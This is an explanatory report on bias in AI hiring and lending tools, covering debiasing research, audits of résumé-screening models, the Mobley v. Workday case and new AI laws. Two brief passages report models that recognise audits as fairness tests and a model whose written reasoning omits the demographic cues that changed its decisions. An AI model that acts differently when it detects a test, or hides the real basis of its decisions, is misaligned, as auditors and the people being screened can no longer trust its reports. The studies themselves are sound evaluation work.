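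In principle, the developer needs to know only which characteristic matters, and the bank needs no record of its applicants' sex. But the bank must be able to insert the module and choose which parameters to train. It can do that with open weights, while on a hosted service the host would have to offer the option. Word swapping also works better for sex, where "he" and "she" can be exchanged, than for race, which is often indicated by less obvious clues in a text.

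### An objective for the worst-served group

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error over all examples, so a large group can dominate it. *Distributionally robust optimisation* instead minimises the error of whichever group the model currently serves worst:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the largest value of E[error | group g] across all groups g.

Suppose 900 of the bank's files concern men, with an average error of 0.2, and 100 concern women, with an average error of 0.8. The overall average is 0.26. Lowering the men's error to 0.15 and raising the women's to 0.9 reduces the average to 0.225, which is an improvement under ordinary training. Under the robust objective the result is worse, because the worst group's error has risen from 0.8 to 0.9.

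Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) adapted this idea to BERT and three related models in *Robust Debias*. They trained the models to fill in hidden words in about 157,000 template sentences, such as "What do you think of middle aged dads?" with "dads" hidden. Their groups are clusters of sentences rather than groups of people. A small network sorts the sentences into six clusters, giving extra weight to kinds of bias that appear less often, and training then concentrates on the sentences with the largest errors within those clusters.

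On a test where 50 per cent means no preference for stereotyped sentences, BERT scored 59.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on these sentences and 52.3 with the new method. RoBERTa scored 65.1 and 54.9 respectively. The models' preference for meaningful sentences over nonsense did not weaken. When the researchers added a larger number of sentences about age, disability and body type, BERT's score with the new method worsened to 56.5, compared with 63.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper mentions a single training run per method in one place and an average over five random seeds in another, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

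Gandhi and colleagues say the method works with any dataset or task, but all their tests measured stereotypes in the models themselves, not decisions about people. The RoBERTa experiments showed that a better stereotype score can do little for surgeons. If "error" means disagreement with the bank's labels, which record the loan officers' decisions, then reducing the error for women means copying the officers' unfair refusals more faithfully.

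The developer doesn't need to know the task or do anything. The deployer needs control over the training objective, which a service that only accepts a file of examples doesn't provide. The method doesn't need lists of gendered or religious words, but someone has to label each sentence with the kind of bias it concerns. The researchers used a collection of templates that already had these labels, which a bank's correspondence would lack.

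### Cleaning the customer's text

A deployer that can't change the training objective can still change its data. Simple rebalancing failed in the RoBERTa experiments, possibly because it left the wording alone. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a more thorough procedure that changes the wording as well:

1. A language model proposes words that identify each group, and a person checks the list.
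2. A program counts how often each group appears.
3. A language model finds stereotyped sentences and rates how strongly they generalise, and the program removes the worst.
4. The program rewrites some of the remaining sentences about the more common group so that they concern the less common one.

In the text they used, 72 per cent of the gendered words were male. Their imbalance score is the distance from an even split, which was 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22. The procedure removed about 13,000 sentences and rewrote about 80,000, which lowered the score to 0.08.

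Rewriting is hard to do accurately. One human checker found that a basic version that only swapped words made the right choice in just 40 of 100 sentences about gender and 6 of 100 about religion. A more careful version used a language model to check grammar and context and got 77 and 46 right, but it rejected so many possible changes that it hardly altered the balance for age or religion.

The researchers then fine-tuned three models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the gender data. They also fine-tuned the same models on the uncleaned text, a comparison many earlier studies omitted. The table shows results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the careful version of the cleaning. The last two rows show the paper's imbalance scores converted into percentages.

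| Test | Ideal | Original model | Tuned on uncleaned text | Tuned on cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score on Reddit conversations | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| Gender bias on questions with too little evidence | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| Stereotyped sentence preferred | 50% | 64% | 60% | 63% |
| Female share of gendered words, stereotypically male jobs | 50% | 21% | 20% | 47% |
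| Female share of gendered words, stereotypically female jobs | 50% | 71% | 60% | 74% |

Tuning on the uncleaned text improved the original model's scores on the first three tests more than tuning on the cleaned text did, so the cleaning doesn't explain the improvement. Both kinds of tuning also reduced the model's general ability, lowering its score on a common-sense test from 60 per cent to about 54.

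Cleaning did have a clear effect when the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a". The completions became almost evenly split between male and female for stereotypically male jobs, but more female than before for stereotypically female jobs. The rewriting had only turned male sentences into female ones, so it added women everywhere, including in jobs the model already associated with them. Görge and colleagues conclude that a deployer has to choose changes that counter the biases already in the model, and that developers should clean their data during pre-training where possible.

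The procedure doesn't require the developer to know the task. It works from group words in the text, so the bank wouldn't need each applicant's sex on file, but it would need people who can check word lists and rewritten sentences. The procedure doesn't change the labels, so the officers' refusals would stay in the loan data. To learn whether the cleaning had helped, the bank would have to fine-tune the model twice, once on the original text and once on the cleaned text, and compare both versions with the model it started from.

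## Résumé screening with general-purpose models: outside audits and the developer's reply

The researchers in the last three sections mostly worked with models whose parameters they could download. Outsiders checking a closed commercial model can usually only send it text and read the answer, as any customer can. In March 2024, the news organisation Bloomberg tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way to see whether the models ranked job applicants differently depending on their names.

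### Bloomberg's test

Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* reproduces the Bloomberg reporters' account of their method. The reporters took four real job advertisements from large US companies, for an HR specialist, a software engineer, a retail manager and a financial analyst. For each job, they had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés, with the same education, years of experience and last job title. They also collected 800 names, 100 for each of eight groups: Black, White, Hispanic and Asian women and men. In each run, they gave every résumé a name from a different group, shuffled the order and asked the model to rank the candidates. They did this 1,000 times per job, so a model that ignored names would have put each group first about 125 times.

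For the engineering job, GPT ranked names distinctive of Black women first in only 11 per cent of runs, 36 per cent less often than the best-placed group, whose share must have been about 17 per cent. The Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems* reports that, for the financial analyst job, GPT ranked Asian women first more than twice as often as Black men. No group fared badly for every job, but GPT seldom ranked men first for the HR and retail jobs, in which women have historically been the majority.

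Lerner, whose company runs practice interviews for engineers, checked whether chance could explain Bloomberg's published counts. Chance could not explain the GPT-3.5 counts for two of the four jobs, financial analyst and HR specialist. It could explain the GPT-4 counts for all four, though only narrowly for HR specialist. Her headline, that ChatGPT "isn't racist", doesn't fit half of her GPT-3.5 results. She also found nothing significant for the engineering job, but shares of 11 and 17 per cent over 1,000 runs would have been significant on her test, so she and Bloomberg were probably using different counts for that job.

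### OpenAI's reply

This report relies on two press paraphrases of OpenAI's reply, which differ. According to ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace*, OpenAI said that results from "out-of-the-box" models might not reflect how customers use them, and that businesses could remove names from résumés before screening. In DiBenedetto's Mashable report, *AI shows clear racial bias when used for job recruiting*, OpenAI makes a stronger claim, that the test doesn't reflect how most clients use its models and that many clients fine-tune the responses to reduce bias. Neither article gives figures for how many clients do this or how well it works.

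OpenAI has a point, because Bloomberg tested the model before any employer had adapted it. A recruiting firm might well remove names, add instructions or have a person check the ranking. Bloomberg couldn't test those arrangements because they are private. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* argues that tests of open models could approximate the effect of proprietary hiring systems. Such tests may approximate the effect of the underlying model, but not of any safeguards a firm has added.

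The reply is weak evidence too, because it lists steps customers could take but doesn't show that they take them. Citing fine-tuning as reassurance is especially odd, since fine-tuning can add bias, as in the bank example. OpenAI has studied how names affect its models, but *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* looks at the names of the chatbot's users and treats résumé screening as a different scenario.

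Bloomberg knew how the base model behaved and OpenAI knew what customers could change, but neither showed what happened to any job applicant. Researchers can at least test the suggested safeguards one at a time.

### Removing the names

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on nameless résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore. They kept the qualifications the same but added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with women or men from one of four ethnic groups. For example, a Malay candidate might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, and a male candidate might build computers.

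The models that the researchers asked to guess ethnicity and gender did so with high accuracy. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and inferred gender mainly from activities and hobbies. When models compared each résumé with a version that had none of these details, the best-treated group's win rate was on average about 6.5 percentage points above the worst-treated group's. Chinese men did best overall, and Indian and Malay women were usually near the bottom.

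Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less about an applicant's demographic group. An employer could delete hobbies along with names, but could hardly delete languages when the job requires them.

### Instructions that stop working

An employer can also tell the model not to discriminate, but an early test with GPT-4 had mixed results. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) added disability-related items, such as a leadership award for autism, to résumés and found that the model ranked them lower. Written instructions not to be ableist helped for five of the six disabilities tested, but the résumés for only three of the six then ranked above the one without the extra items.

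Earlier studies had found that a sentence or two against discrimination worked well to reduce race and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions also worked in conditions closer to real hiring. They took 111 real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

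With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. In Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 for some individual combinations.

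The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men in every model and setting where they appeared. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused them, but removing it left the gaps about the same size.

Asking the three closed models to reason in writing before they answered made the gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. An employer could therefore test its prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding an ordinary sentence about standards. Reading the model's explanations wouldn't help the employer notice the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

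### Changing the model's internal values

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a method that ignores the prompt and alters the numbers inside the model as it reads. First they ran the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and averaged its internal values for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, u, for race or gender. They then changed the model's internal values v, at every layer and for every piece of text, to

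v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where the sum covers race and gender, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If women average 2 along the gender direction and men average 4, then b is 3. A résumé at 3.8 moves to 3, and so does one at 2.1, so the later layers can no longer tell them apart along that direction.

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing everything along that direction, much as SentDebias does, but this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

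The midpoint method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two of the four models, but by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. The bias tests mostly left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups.

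This method requires reading and changing the model's internal values while it runs. An employer with an open-weight model can do that if it has the engineers. A customer of GPT-4o or Claude gets only text, so Karvonen and Marks could show the bias in the closed models but could try their remedy only on open ones.

A developer could apply the edit for its customers without needing their files, because the directions came from invented scenarios. It probably shouldn't do so for every request, since answers to medical questions may need to take sex into account. It could instead offer the edit as a setting and let employers, who know the task is hiring, decide whether to turn it on.

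### Do newer models still favour some names?

The disadvantage for Black applicants that Bloomberg reported has mostly disappeared from simple tests of newer models, and in some models it has reversed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings. For each posting, the researchers created pairs of candidates who differed only in their names and asked the model whether to call each one. The table gives the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points.

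| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, although two of those results were weak. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they didn't test this, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was their only model from 2023. Another audit of the same model, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, found that it favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. The two audits had similar results for Black men but different results for gender, so even the direction of a bias can depend on the audit's method.

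*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the most careful test of recent models. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models rated applications with Black names about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference fell short of the corrected threshold.

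The researchers also found a problem with the usual kind of audit. When they gave a model four identical applications under different names, it always ranked them equal, and in 89 per cent of cases it later described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They therefore relied on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality, which the models described unprompted as fairness tests only 2 per cent of the time. In those rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race or gender. An employer can address this by shuffling the order of the applications, as Bloomberg did.

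These results are encouraging for the newer models, but the prompts were minimal. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with simple prompts, and saw it only after they added details about the employer. An employer that uses a long prompt about its culture and standards can't assume that Vohra and Ravikiran's result applies to its own screening.

Results also vary between recent models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four open-weight models with 400 first names. It found 29 significant differences between groups in Nemotron 3 Ultra and none in MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. A customer that switches models could therefore gain or lose a bias even if its prompt stays the same.

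### Averages that hide bias

An overall gap of zero can still hide bias in particular jobs. An experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 used 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, explains that the models marked applicants down in occupations where their gender was the minority, and that the effects on women and men nearly cancelled out. In occupations less than 10 per cent female, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. Telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per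 cent.

Bloomberg's results varied by job in much the same way. Vohra and Ravikiran might have missed such a pattern because their comparisons combine results from 12 applications in each field.

An audit's findings also depend on which decision it tests, and an audit that looked only at who got an interview would miss differences in suggested pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models suggest salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model suggested more for the male version, by 1 to 3 per cent on average. Part of the gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert.

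All these studies use invented applications or altered résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's hiring algorithms. These are specialised tools, so the results are weak evidence about GPT or Claude, but they show what an outside auditor normally can't see. About 26 per cent of applications from Black candidates went to positions where the algorithm's results would count as adverse impact, a legal measure of unequal selection rates. Earlier research that pooled a vendor's data had found very little adverse impact.

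Employers can make this comparison for their own jobs, and vendors can make it across all their customers. Companies that hold outcome data can also check whether a model's judgements are accurate. Lerner compared GPT-4's scores for several thousand engineers with their results in practice interviews and found the scores only slightly better than guessing. The model also overrated people from prestigious universities, which a test that changes only names would not have revealed. Bommasani and colleagues say they are the only independent group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms at this scale, because companies rarely share the data. Sometimes companies share it only when a court orders them to, as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

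## Mobley v. Workday: who holds the evidence of bias in a hiring tool

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer turned him down. He is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies the claim, and no court has decided whether he is right. The rulings so far cover whom he can sue, who can join him, and which records Workday must hand over.

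### What Workday sells

Workday sells human resources software by subscription, and says that more than 11,500 organisations use it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Someone who clicks on a job advertisement often lands on a Workday page within the employer's website and uploads a résumé there. The lawsuit now concerns three optional features that help the employer sort the applications:

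- Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills from the job posting and from the application, compares them, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
- Spotlight measures how well an application meets the job's requirements.
- Fetch looks through past applicants for people who might suit a new opening.

Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch in 2024, when it bought HiredScore. As a vendor, Workday sits between the people who built the models, some of them at another firm, and the employers, who turn the features on, configure them and choose whom to interview.

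When he sued, Mobley had only the evidence that any applicant has. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which suggests both his age and his race. He applied to one employer at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another employer turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there. The timing suggests that software made at least one of these decisions, but it doesn't show what the software based the decision on.

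Mobley's main legal theory is *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. He must show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity, none of which a rejected applicant can do from his own emails.

### A vendor as its customers' agent

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it contained too few facts, according to Clearinghouse's chronology of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley filed a more detailed complaint, and that July Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed (Lin, 2024, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

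Federal law forbids employers to discriminate and defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers have given it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or advancing them to interviews. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because an agency finds workers for employers.

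Workday relied on an earlier appeal ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable for discrimination at work, because an employer facing damages will quickly correct its own supervisors. Lin replied that, on the facts alleged, Workday's customers did not have that kind of control over its algorithms. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew what was happening. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable in such a case unless vendors could be liable as agents.

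Under this theory, a vendor becomes liable only if its software takes part in the judgement instead of applying the employer's own rule. If an employer sorts its applicants by age in a spreadsheet and ignores the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. Which description fits Workday is a question of fact, and at that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. Other courts need not follow her ruling, because it comes from a trial court.

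### Can one lawsuit cover many employers?

In 2025 Mobley asked to pursue the age claim as a *collective action*, which other applicants over 40 could opt into. Lin agreed on 16 May in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The standard at this stage is low, and the law firm DWT notes that courts grant such requests almost routinely. The only consequence is that other applicants receive notice that they can join. After the parties have gathered evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to reconsider and break up the group.

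The collective includes people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, or Workday must have rejected the person automatically. Workday said customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in this period, and that hundreds of millions of people might qualify.

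Its most interesting objection was that there was no single practice to put on trial. Employers decide whether to use the AI features at all. The complaint also covered a tool called Workday Assessment Connector, which Mobley says learns from each employer's existing staff and preferences, so that if an employer tends to pass over a protected group, the tool recommends fewer of them. In that case, Workday argued, any effect on older applicants would depend on who already worked at each company. (It also said that this tool merely connects employers to other firms' AI, but offered no evidence for that.)

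This argument is serious on technical grounds. In the RoBERTa experiments, the customer's data explained far more of the bias in the occupation task than the original model did. A tool trained separately on data from a software company with a young staff and a hospital with staff of all ages could well score older people lower at the software company but not at the hospital.

Lin said the possibility that effects varied was no reason to refuse collective treatment at such an early stage. Applicants to employers that left the AI switched off were outside the collective anyway. She also pointed out that nearly every large disparate impact case includes regions or divisions with a weaker effect, or none. In a case about promotions at the retailer Costco, the company's expert wanted to analyse each region separately, but the court accepted nationwide figures, partly because top management set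 the promotion practices. Lin thought evidence about the system could show, for everyone at once, whether any disparity came from employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms. Workday could return later with proof that its system did not work uniformly.

The judge also rejected Workday's claim that it recommends nobody, because a "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend. To seek an injunction, applicants did not need to prove that they were qualified, because the injury they allege is having to compete on unequal terms.

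This seems legally right for a preliminary stage, but it leaves a hard statistical problem for later. Suppose the tool recommends 20 per cent of applicants at one employer and 60 per cent at another, regardless of age. The first employer gets 800 older and 200 younger applicants, and the second gets 200 older and 800 younger. In total, the tool recommends 280 of the 1,000 older applicants and 520 of the 1,000 younger ones. The combined figures show a gap of 24 percentage points, even though age affected none of the recommendations.

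Combining records can also hide a real gap, which may be why earlier research missed the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found. A sound analysis would compare older and younger applicants for the same job at the same employer, then add up the results across employers. It would need every applicant's score, employer, job and approximate age.

### Who used the tool?

Applicants cannot tell whether an employer has switched on Workday's AI, so that information had to come from someone else. On 29 July 2025, Judge Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that used HiredScore features. According to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025), Workday had objected that it deployed those features only after Mobley sued.

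The plaintiffs then proposed to show applicants a list of all Workday's customers and let them tick the ones they had applied to. Workday said this would be unfair to its customers and could harm its competitive position. Lin accepted that publishing the full customer list could do harm. According to HR Dive, Workday instead had to give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had enabled AI features, and the administrator would check whether each applicant was eligible to join.

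The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of their later trouble in obtaining data by being slow to use what they had. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) notes that they received a customer list from Workday on 7 October 2025 but had not subpoenaed a single employer by mid-January. Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

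### The discovery order of May 2026

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. The plaintiffs first asked Workday for data showing which groups people belonged to in the material it used to check its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles the discovery disputes, accepted this answer in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She asked for fuller arguments on two other requests, one for the bias tests themselves and one for customers' applicant data. A year later, on 29 May 2026, she ruled for Workday on both.

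A party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Under Workday's standard contract, the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reports. Workday keeps each customer's records in a separate area of its systems. The contract lets Workday disclose those records when the law requires it, but the customer can go to court to stop the disclosure. Beeler held that control means a legal right to obtain the data on demand, and that Workday had no such right.

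The result is somewhat circular. The contract allows Workday to hand over the data under a court order, but the court declined to issue one because the contract gives Workday no right to the data. A year earlier, Lin had mentioned the same clause as a reason to think Workday could probably reach the records it needed to notify applicants. The two rulings are compatible, since Lin was deciding only whether notice was feasible and left the clause's exact scope open. But they show that access to the records depends heavily on contract terms that applicants have never seen. Like the companies that host fine-tuned models, Workday does not gain a right to use a customer's data by storing it.

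The bias tests raised a different issue, *attorney-client privilege*, which protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Workday tests Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch for bias. It told the court that its lawyers direct this work, select the data and use the results to advise the company, and that only people who need the material for that purpose can see it. The plaintiffs replied that privilege does not cover underlying facts. *AI Governance*, by Favro, explains that Beeler considered the data more than bare facts because the lawyers' choice of data could reveal their thinking about the case. She agreed that the data had some value as evidence, though it was "not the best evidence" of disparate impact.

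Workday had also said in a published fact sheet that it tests its AI for bias. The plaintiffs argued that it could not advertise the tests and then hide them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Beeler disagreed, holding that merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not give up the privilege. An employer that reads the fact sheet learns that Workday ran tests, but not the results.

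PYMNTS, summarising an analysis by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits. But Favro describes the test data as privileged, as do Maatman and colleagues.

The plaintiffs won one request. Workday uses its own tools to hire staff, so Beeler ordered it to produce its EEO-1 reports, which count employees by job category, race and sex, and its records for the federal office that monitors government contractors. She considered these documents relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities. But they describe only one employer out of thousands, and EEO-1 reports do not cover age.

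### What evidence remains

| Evidence | Who has it | Can the plaintiffs get it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Which employers enabled the AI features** | Workday | Workday had to give a list to an outside administrator |
| **Applicants' scores and signs of their age** | Employers own the records; Workday stores them | From employers, by agreement or subpoena |
| **Who got an interview or a job** | Employers own the records; Workday stores at least some | From employers, by agreement or subpoena |
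| **Workday's bias tests** | Workday and its lawyers | No |
| **Workday's own workforce reports** | Workday | Yes |

A subpoena can require an organisation outside the lawsuit to produce documents, but the plaintiffs have to serve one on each employer. An employer can object that the request is too burdensome or would expose confidential information. The plaintiffs must then negotiate or ask a court to enforce the subpoena, often in the employer's part of the country. Workday describes the proposed claims as covering thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers over six years.

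Even employers willing to share their records will send different information. One may ask applicants for their year of graduation while another asks only for their employment history, and the plaintiffs would have to estimate age from whichever they got. They would also need to know when each employer switched a feature on and what settings it used. If only some employers comply, the sample may not represent the rest. Employers whose records show the most bias have the most reason to resist, because evidence that Workday's tool was biased is also evidence that they used a biased tool.

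Some employers have already answered the plaintiffs' subpoenas by sending them back to Workday for the data. Beeler noted this in her order and encouraged the parties to reach an agreement, but she did not say who had to yield.

### The California claims

By then the lawsuit had grown. In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three more named plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination, and claims under California's employment law. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a ruling on the new complaint on 6 March 2026 changed little.

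The next ruling, on 22 June, mattered more. Lin let the California claims proceed, even though applicants might live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed because, under California law, an agent is directly liable for what it does itself on an employer's behalf.

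That could help somewhat with the evidence problem. The plaintiffs would not have to prove that each employer broke California law before holding Workday responsible. But they would still have to show that the tool disadvantaged a protected group, and most of the records that could show this belong to the employers.

Lin also allowed a disability claim in which one plaintiff alleges that screening software can detect medical leave, or work patterns typical of someone recovering from illness, and mark applicants down for it. To test this, an analyst would need applicants' full employment histories as well as their scores. Lin struck out a separate theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer for using the tools on its own applicants, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

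### Workday's case against the group

The plaintiffs have since asked to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November 2026 and also asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny, which reviewed both filings, reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

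Workday also compares the employers mentioned in the applicants' own statements. Of these, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. The numbers suggest that many people in the collective encountered Workday's AI less often than they assumed, because fewer than one in five of these employers had a feature on. They are much weaker evidence about bias, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and a tool could make older applicants somewhat less likely to succeed without changing the kinds of reply they get. A better test would compare success rates by age at employers with and without the features, or at one employer before and after it switched them on.

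According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the age discrimination case is missing important evidence. But the plaintiffs had asked for records from which an expert could have estimated age, and Workday successfully opposed producing them, so the court can infer very little from the missing analysis about how the tool treats older people.

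### Confidentiality or measurement

Applicants have the most at stake in confidentiality. Their files may mention illnesses and past salaries, which they disclosed to one employer for one job. Employers have an interest too, since the records show how they recruit, and they signed contracts on the understanding that Workday would not pass the data on. If a court could override those contracts whenever someone sued Workday, some employers would probably share less data with the company.

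The argument for privilege is that companies will test more honestly if a bad result can't be used against them in court. This is partly persuasive, because vendors could stop testing if they feared the results. But privilege also makes it harder for deployers to see those results. Favro warns that a company may lose the privilege if it lets test data circulate more widely, inside or outside the company. A vendor that found its tool marking down older applicants would therefore take a legal risk by showing its customers the results, or perhaps even by sharing them widely among its own engineers. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate for a vendor's bias-test results before they sign, while Maatman and colleagues advise companies that use AI in hiring to run their tests under a lawyer's direction. If vendors follow the same advice, they will have a legal reason to withhold the results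 that employers are told to negotiate for.

Much of the conflict over applicant data looks avoidable. The plaintiffs have conceded that they don't need applicants' names. Under a court's confidentiality order, an independent expert could receive scores, job numbers, outcomes and graduation years from each employer, and report only the comparisons between age groups. The court already uses an outside administrator to protect the list of customers. Bommasani and colleagues' study of one vendor's records shows that a comparison on this scale is practical when the companies cooperate. The sides would still argue about how to estimate age and which jobs to compare.

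A government agency could in principle collect the same records, but this has become harder. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* notes that a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop enforcing the law on the basis of disparate impact. The order does not affect private lawsuits. The EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, still often asks for data on many applicants at once, according to Culicover and DeGroff (2026). But they describe a recent case in which a court refused to enforce the agency's demands for information unconnected to the complaint that had prompted them.

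On 9 March 2027 Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion to certify the classes and Workday's motion to dissolve the age collective. If Workday wins on both, each applicant would have to pursue their claims individually. Someone who had applied to 100 employers might then need records from all of them, and even those would be little help in showing a disparity that appears only across thousands of other people's applications.

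## Two laws that divide duties: Colorado's 2026 act and the EU AI Act

Judge Lin had to apply decades-old employment laws to Workday by treating it as the employers' agent. Colorado and the European Union have instead passed laws that give developers and deployers separate duties. Both also set out what happens when a customer changes a model, but they treat the bank with the biased loan officers quite differently.

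### Why Colorado replaced its first act

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Its other requirements included annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and reports of discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Under the duty of care, a developer might have broken the law simply by never testing a lending model for bias.

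Governor Jared Polis signed the act with "reservations" about its effect on innovation, and other leading Colorado Democrats had similar concerns, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. In August 2025 a special session postponed the start to 30 June 2026 but changed nothing else, as xAI (2026) complained when it sued the state the following April. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May 2026 and gave it final passage on 12 May, with one vote against in the Senate and six in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, so the first act never took effect.

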